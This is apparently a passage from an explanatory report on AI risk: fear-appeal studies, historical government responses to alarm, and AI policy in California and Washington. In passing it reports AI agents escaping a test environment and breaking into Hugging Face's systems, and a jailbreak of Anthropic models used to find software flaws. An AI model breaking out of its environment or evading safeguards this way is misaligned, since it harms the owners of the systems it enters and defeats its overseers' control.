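This is a good reply as long as the practical steps stay difficult. But screening customers and tracking materials also work by denying access, to laboratory supplies instead of AI models. If they fail, the remaining defences can only limit an outbreak that has already begun. A hospital can recover from ransomware and learn from it, but millions of people may die in the first engineered pandemic. The case for delaying a model's release is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, provided governments use the time to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins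 want open-weight models to be tested on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards, along with early investment in DNA screening, disease monitoring and protective equipment.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a broader criticism, that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate AI itself. It argues that they look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that how much people use AI matters as well as how many use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that a single conversation can shape an important decision.

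One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites research from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in effect that AI had passed the typical member of the public but was about 20% behind the best human forecasters. If the trend in that research continued, AI would match the best forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but it would come close to doing so.

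Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The same critic cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. This is weak evidence because people lose nothing by being persuaded in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests in which people have little to lose. The critic also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases are closer to what they predicted about, but they do not compare AI with trained humans.

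Some expectations that Narayanan and Kapoor shared with their opponents have fared worse. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By May 2026, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes, AI was producing new mathematical proofs, and an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so Narayanan and Kapoor may yet be right that real-world experiments will slow discovery in other fields. Both sides also expected that AI would not operate autonomously for long periods before it could match top humans at virtually everything. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and carried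 out thousands of actions.

None of this refutes the forecast of slow economic change, which will take many more years to test. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans is in use within a decade, and they think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

The answer matters more for some of their policies than for others. In 2025 they sorted resilience measures into four groups. Three, which include early warning systems, research funding and whistleblower protection, would help however AI developed. The other group includes open model releases, which spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommended pursuing measures in this group cautiously and being ready to change course. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*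 accepts that their conclusions about resilience can hold despite its criticisms. Faster progress than they expected is a reason to reconsider open releases, but it makes offline backups and vaccine stockpiles more urgent.

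## What frightening messages do to public opinion

Critics of alarm and advocates of plain warning both make claims about how people react to frightening messages, and researchers have tested some of these claims. The results look contradictory unless one separates four outcomes that a message may change: what people believe, such as how likely they think extinction is; how much they worry; whether they support a policy; and whether they act, such as by signing a petition. Someone can think a catastrophe is likely but worry little because it seems distant, or favour AI regulation for years without ever writing to a legislator.

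### Threat and the power to act

Most research on frightening messages comes from public health, where researchers call them fear appeals. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages against heavy drinking, starts from Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a leading account of when fear appeals work. In this model, people who hear a warning judge both the threat (how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them) and efficacy (whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out). If both seem high, they try to control the danger, as when a smoker quits. If the threat seems high but efficacy seems low, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the person who raised it.

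A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments on more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. The messages worked better when they told people what to do about the threat, and when they asked for a single act rather than a lasting habit. The meta-analysis found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired, although Witte's model would suggest that there are some.

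Frightening messages have backfired in individual experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of attempts to promote vaccination, cites an experiment in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which some researchers think fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

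Part of the disagreement may be about which outcome to count. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 studies, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw a flipchart without one.

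These findings apply only roughly to AI. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but one letter to a legislator does almost nothing by itself, and any benefit goes to everyone. A campaign against extinction therefore has more trouble than a vaccination campaign in persuading people that their own action would help.

### Belief and worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant outside the control group saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits. The control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

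The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. So a few headlines can change beliefs about extinction slightly. People still rated present harms as considerably more likely.

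An hour of argument might shift opinion more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Among the 89 people with matched answers from before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

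This audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard survey also had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people filled in only the first questionnaire, and they may have been less convinced than those who filled in both. The survey does suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who already know the arguments, but it can't show whether the change lasted.

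How a writer presents a harm also affects how much readers worry. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims did so more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This fits Sunstein's account of probability neglect, in which people respond more to an image than to a number. The worry a story causes is therefore a poor measure of how much worry the danger deserves.

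### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Researchers have tested the distraction claim most directly. Price quotes a version from the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. If talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, people who have just read about it should care less about bias, misinformation and job losses.

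Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that catastrophic headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In their first experiment, people who read the headlines rated AI's capability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third, the difference was 0.12 points, which was not significant after correction. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious the impact of present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce this drop and instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero.

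This is good evidence that a warning about extinction does not make ordinary readers much less concerned about present harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators and editors, who, unlike survey participants, have to ration their time. Five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Critics such as Lennard can still argue that companies use long-term risks to steer officials, but they need evidence about officials to support that claim.

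### Support for policies

Making people more worried about AI does not necessarily make them more supportive of government action. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group saw no date. Taken together, the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment but hardly changed their support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income.

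The university's account is inconsistent about which forecasts worried people. It first says the shorter timelines caused slightly more anxiety, then reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. If so, a campaigner who says disaster is two years away could persuade fewer people than one who says it is decades away, even if the short forecast is right. But this experiment was about jobs, and people who doubted a two-year forecast in early 2024 had seen much weaker AI than exists now.

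Focus groups in 2026 also suggest that support for regulation does not depend on fear of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds in July and August, in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of more regulation.

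The first script did not make catastrophe plausible enough. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing the more distant dangers as implausible fearmongering. The firm also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are a poor guide to how common a reaction is. Still, if an actual incident convinces people who are not persuaded by famous names, repeating experts' estimates may be a weak way to warn them.

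Frightening messages may add little support partly because support was already high. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. A pilot by Noah Wilson found a larger effect, with 56% of participants saying they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. But asking people whether an article changed their minds encourages them to say yes, so Menon and Zhang's random assignment provides better evidence.

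### What moves people to act

Messages about extinction have done worst in tests of what would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking from four messages the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and extinction came last overall, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

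This method forces people to choose, which separates the messages more clearly than ratings do, but it only ranks them. One theme would have come last whether all 18 messages would have sent people to a protest or none would have. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial of climate messages on 350,000 people. Beforehand, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent, directive ones did better in the trial.

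The British study that Ng cites against alarmist campaigns offers stronger evidence on this point. He does not name it, but he credits *AI PANIC*, a newsletter by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, which covered a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* This is very probably a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, participants read about different harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

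The index appears to measure each theme against the strongest, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted. More than a quarter of all participants had taken the easy step of signing a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. If this result holds elsewhere, a campaign could frighten many people but lead few of them to act.

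Weiss-Blatt's headline, that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", treats concern and willingness to act as one outcome. A low score for willingness to act does not show that people are unconcerned. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. The essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which the figure had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, so the level of concern seems to depend a good deal on the poll.

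Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the risk of extinction mobilises few people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experiments showing these effects for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence opinion. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983. Nearly everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, comparing AI with nuclear war conveys how bad a disaster might be but doesn't help people imagine how AI would cause one.

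Witte's model suggests another explanation, that people can see how to stop a data centre but not how to stop superintelligence. The essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data-centre project. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because marching takes more effort than signing. But the people who signed had a specific project to oppose and a realistic chance of winning. None of these studies gave all participants the same warning about extinction and told only half of them about a credible remedy. That experiment would come closest to testing the message that advocates of a halt want to send.

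A frightening message that fails with the public may still persuade politicians. The same essay reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Legislators can respond to the warning by proposing a law, so efficacy is much less of a problem for them.

All the tests predate September 2026, when the subject of extinction became much more familiar to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, introduced millions of people to the odds that AI researchers give for human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to Fortune (2026). A message that was unfamiliar to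 most participants in 2024 or 2025 might persuade more people now, or might already have persuaded everyone it can.

### Who ran the tests

Several of these researchers have a stake in the results. Soares is president of MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and he was measuring the effect of his own talk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules.

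The campaigners who test these messages have interests in different answers. Soares reports that the extinction argument persuades people, which supports MIRI's strategy of stating it plainly. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also take extinction seriously, report that it performs worst, which supports their own strategy of starting with jobs and children. Campaigners also have a reason to want accurate tests, since a flattering result would lead them to waste money on messages that don't work. The larger randomised experiments by Hoes, Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, who are university political scientists, deserve more weight as evidence about belief and worry. The best evidence about action still comes from groups that want people to act.

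### From opinion to law

Participants in these studies reported how likely they thought a disaster was, how worried they felt, and what they supported or would do. None of the studies measured whether frightening messages lead to better or worse laws, which would require checking whether a resulting law fitted the evidence, addressed the source of the harm, could be corrected and achieved its aim. Support for "AI regulation" could lead to a careful testing requirement or to a ban that legislators soon regret. An experiment could come somewhat closer to measuring the effect on laws by frightening half the participants and asking all of them to choose between a narrow bill and a sweeping one. That would test the critics' claim that fear increases support for sweeping rules, but only among voters, who do not draft bills.

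Public opinion may not influence policymakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The essay argues that money prevails when few people are paying attention, but that votes count for more once an issue decides elections. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise want to make AI a more prominent issue, because they expect that elites and institutions will otherwise decide the outcome.

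They plan to mobilise people over harms such as chatbot-related suicides and use the pressure to win general rules, including safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They think the same rules could later help against catastrophic risks, but admit that the effort might produce only age limits for chatbots. The rules would also need to cover the right dangers. A law written after a child's suicide might require companies to test how their models talk to distressed teenagers, but still let them release a model that can help make a pathogen.

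## What governments have done when alarmed

Experiments can measure how a warning changes opinion, but only the historical record shows what governments do afterwards. We apply the four tests of a good policy (evidence, source, correction and aim) to cases from the atomic bomb to the AI policies of 2026. Fear was never the only influence, so we also consider what else could have produced each result.

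### The atomic scientists

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb set out to frighten the public. They wanted international control of atomic energy and expected mass fear to create public demand for it, according to the historian Paul Boyer's *Fallout* (1998). The chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article, "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science. A 1947 article in *Reader's Digest* imagined a radioactive mist that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

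The US government was working on the same problem. In March 1946 a board under David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, completed the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee the plants that could make bomb material, and license peaceful uses. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that the board chose to control uranium because no one could make a bomb without it, however much they knew. The board also wanted the Authority to do its own advanced research, since an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new threat.

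On paper, the plan did well on the first three tests. It fitted what experts then believed about uranium, it would have controlled the material needed to make a bomb, and its authority could have corrected its own rules as it learned more. But by the 1950s uranium ore had turned out to be much more abundant than experts had thought, and owning every mine no longer looked workable.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to negotiate the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Lilienthal's board had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only after the system was in place. Five days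 after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and setting up enforcement later. Neither side compromised, and the Baruch Plan had failed by early 1947.

Oppenheimer thought the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Summerscales writes that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original report, so Baruch's changes may have done some damage. But a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and the Soviet Union was already secretly building a bomb. A gentler American proposal would probably have failed too. Articles about how a bomb would kill New Yorkers could not change the fact that both governments, though they had reason to fear the bomb, were more afraid of being at each other's mercy.

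Boyer argues that the campaign also helped to produce the arms race it was meant to prevent. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Most Americans had decided they would be safest with more and bigger weapons than anyone else. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had been prominent in the campaign, concluded a year later that the scientists had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that diplomacy was the best way to escape it. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict something similar, because the remedy the scientists recommended no longer seemed possible.

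Boyer goes too far when he says the arms race was rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated. The Soviet Union was building its bomb in any case, and that bomb would have frightened Americans whether or not they had read Urey. The scientists' campaign is better evidence that people who spread fear cannot control how others use it.

The scientists did get one law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the military. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* credits their organisations, which rallied the public and influential politicians. Boyer, however, says the act created only "the appearance of civilian control". It did not slow the building of bombs, which became the commission's job. Congress could pass the act by itself, whereas international control needed Stalin's consent.

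Fear led to a clearer success in the following decade. From 1954, scientists warned that hydrogen bomb tests were spreading strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, into pastures and milk. Officials played down the danger, but the press publicised it. Boyer thinks the resulting alarm was crucial to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. The treaty addressed contamination that had been measured, and it ended the tests causing it, at least by those three countries. It did not restrain the arms race, and much of the public then stopped worrying about nuclear weapons even though the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing.

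### The nuclear freeze

The fear returned in the early 1980s. President Reagan's administration was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and one defence official promised that Americans would survive a nuclear war "if there are enough shovels to go around". In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal led to the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

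Some opponents of AI now want to repeat this. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommends the campaign as a model because its demand was simple and ambitious and applied to both sides. Forsberg had noticed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only their own country to give something up. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October 2026, with partners as varied as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

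On 1 December, Rothman's *National Review* article *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) attacked the choice of the nuclear freeze as a model. He quoted the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Lovely mostly discusses how to build a movement, while Krauthammer was judging the policy, so they could both be right.

Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) objected on strategic grounds that a freeze would make permanent the Soviet Union's gains in nuclear strength over the previous decade. It also objected that a freeze would stop the United States from replacing large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones. The United States is ahead in AI, so an AI freeze would instead leave China in second place. The second objection applies better to AI, because a complete freeze would also stop developers from replacing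 a flawed model with a safer one.

The freeze failed as a treaty proposal. The House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting it in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won re-election and never negotiated a freeze. The case that the movement mattered rests on what his administration did to escape the pressure. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses White House memos from 1982 to show how seriously officials took the movement. Reagan's national security adviser thought the issue might be the administration's most important national security challenge. Another aide advised adopting "freeze language" to win over some of the movement's supporters. In April 1982 Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. That December, Congress held up money for his new MX missile, a delay that *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983)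 credited to the campaign.

One of the administration's concessions was the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the planned deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to History News Network, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. The administration had adopted it to undermine them. The offer was largely for show, but it led to a 1987 treaty in which the two countries agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles.

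Sceptics can reply that the treaty came after the movement had faded, and only because Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. Wittner answers that the peace movement had influenced Gorbachev, who said so in 1988. But a Soviet leader courting Western opinion had good reason to say that, and much of the writing that credits the movement comes from its participants. A former supporter recalled in ZNetwork hearing George Bush claim that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers". Nobody can test that claim, because there was never a freeze.

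The evidence best supports Maar's view in *The Challenge of Peace* that the movement failed in its main aims but forced the administration to soften its language and make serious proposals. The memos show that officials responded to the movement, but not that it caused the treaties.

The same pressure also helped produce a much worse policy. In March 1983, with the campaign apparently gaining strength, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles with lasers and other futuristic weapons. Boyer writes that it surprised even senior Pentagon strategists. The plan promised frightened people a technical means of protection, and both Boyer and Maar think it took away much of the campaign's momentum. It did badly on the test of evidence, because it relied on technology that did not exist, and the shield was never built.

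### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Ng, like many critics of alarm, thinks overblown fear led to regulation that held back nuclear power. The usual American example is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted on 28 March 1979 after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Well over 100,000 people left the area. The presidential commission that investigated expected the radiation to have a negligible effect on physical health and found that the main harm to health was mental stress.

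The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences for about a year, then required changes to equipment, operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. This was quite good safety policy. The investigators had blamed confused operators and poor training as much as faulty equipment, and the new rules dealt with both. No American power reactor has melted since. Reactors also came to run much more reliably, though this was partly because their owners managed them better.

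American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so it cannot be the reason they stopped. They ordered 41 in 1973 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made long projects expensive, and reactors cost far more than their builders had predicted. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

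Fear explains more of what happened to the reactors still under construction in 1979. Builders had to change designs partway through while interest built up on their loans, and these reactors cost much more than those finished earlier. The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the clearest example. After the accident, regulators demanded workable evacuation plans, and the county government decided that the area could not be evacuated safely. The owner finished the plant at a cost of several billion dollars but never sold power from it commercially.

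Fear and cost are hard to separate completely. Regulators added requirements throughout the 1970s, partly because of public opposition, so some of the rise in costs before 1979 already reflected people's worries. But France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island. Its government was committed to nuclear power, and a single state-owned utility ordered many reactors of the same few designs. Alarm therefore probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had already begun in the United States. Utilities burned a great deal of coal in the years that followed, and its smoke killed people without causing nearly as much alarm. A policy can make reactors safer and still leave the public worse off if it pushes utilities towards a more dangerous source of power.

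### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the clearest example in AI policy of lawmakers acting on a fear of catastrophe before one had happened. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to prevent very capable models from helping someone cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to disaster.

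The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections are reasonable, although the bill's supporters could reply that new and unexpected abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Many technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, so Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto.

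Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In a 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Senate Bill 53, which he signed that September, includes all three. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must usually report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year and suggest updates, which makes the law easier to correct.

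The law is weaker at achieving its aim. A company can describe its precautions honestly, follow them, and still lose control of a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the strictest rules cover, which take in $500 million a year.

In California, alarm about AI led to an ambitious bill. Criticism stopped it, and a year later the state had a narrower law that more people could accept. The drawback is that this law mostly collects information. Legislators had time to revise because no catastrophe had occurred. California's experience does not fit the claim that fear leads to hasty and sweeping laws, and it gives some support to Anthropic's argument that early warnings lead to calmer rules.

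### Washington in 2026

In 2026, models with exceptional hacking skills and AI agents that broke out of a test environment made the danger look much more immediate. The federal government had no statute like California's, and it acted far more quickly.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it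 said that other public models could find them too.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The order lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

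Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the danger, and officials may have known something they did not share. Even so, they were wrong to give no public reasons that outsiders could check. The order was also poorly targeted, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic was an unlikely attacker. The government corrected the order quickly, but through private bargaining rather than an appeal or a published standard. It did obtain stronger safeguards, but in the process it cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

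The order was precautionary, burdened customers who had done nothing wrong, and bypassed normal lawmaking, which are the three features Kapoor and Narayanan consider extraordinary. Of all the cases here, it comes closest to what critics of alarm predict. But fear may not be the whole explanation. Relations between the White House and Anthropic had been bad since at least the autumn of 2025, when Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering. Officials also had no agreed procedure for deciding when a model was too dangerous, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect security agencies to take over in that situation. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

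Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Nolan, officials thought that model had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Treating similar models alike is better than singling out one company, but developers still had few published rules to follow.

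In July the worry shifted to China when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI initially held back but later joined them. Amodei did not sign, but he also opposed a ban and proposed the narrower measures described earlier.

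This alarm combined fears that criminals would misuse a model and that American companies would lose customers to a cheaper one. As Amodei argued, a ban would mainly have eased the second fear. No general ban followed. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees were still warning that American companies were adopting Chinese models, and recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In this case powerful companies wanted the technology to stay available, and alarm alone was not enough to overcome their opposition.

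The White House turned to voluntary commitments in the autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

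The accord addresses the source of the harm better than the June order because it places duties on the companies that build the models rather than on their foreign customers. It also includes outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. Because the accord is voluntary, it is easy to revise but also easy to abandon. The sequence of deadlines is a little odd, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the minimum standards. Whether the accord makes AI safer will depend on what those standards require and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

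## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

People who want more than voluntary commitments often look to nuclear nonproliferation, the best-known case of governments limiting the spread of a technology that many of them could have acquired. The Washington Free Beacon reported in the summer of 2026 that Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, had called in *Foreign Affairs* for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty". Judging such a proposal requires knowing what the nuclear regime achieved, what governments gave up for it, and which of the conditions it depended on also hold for AI.

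### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

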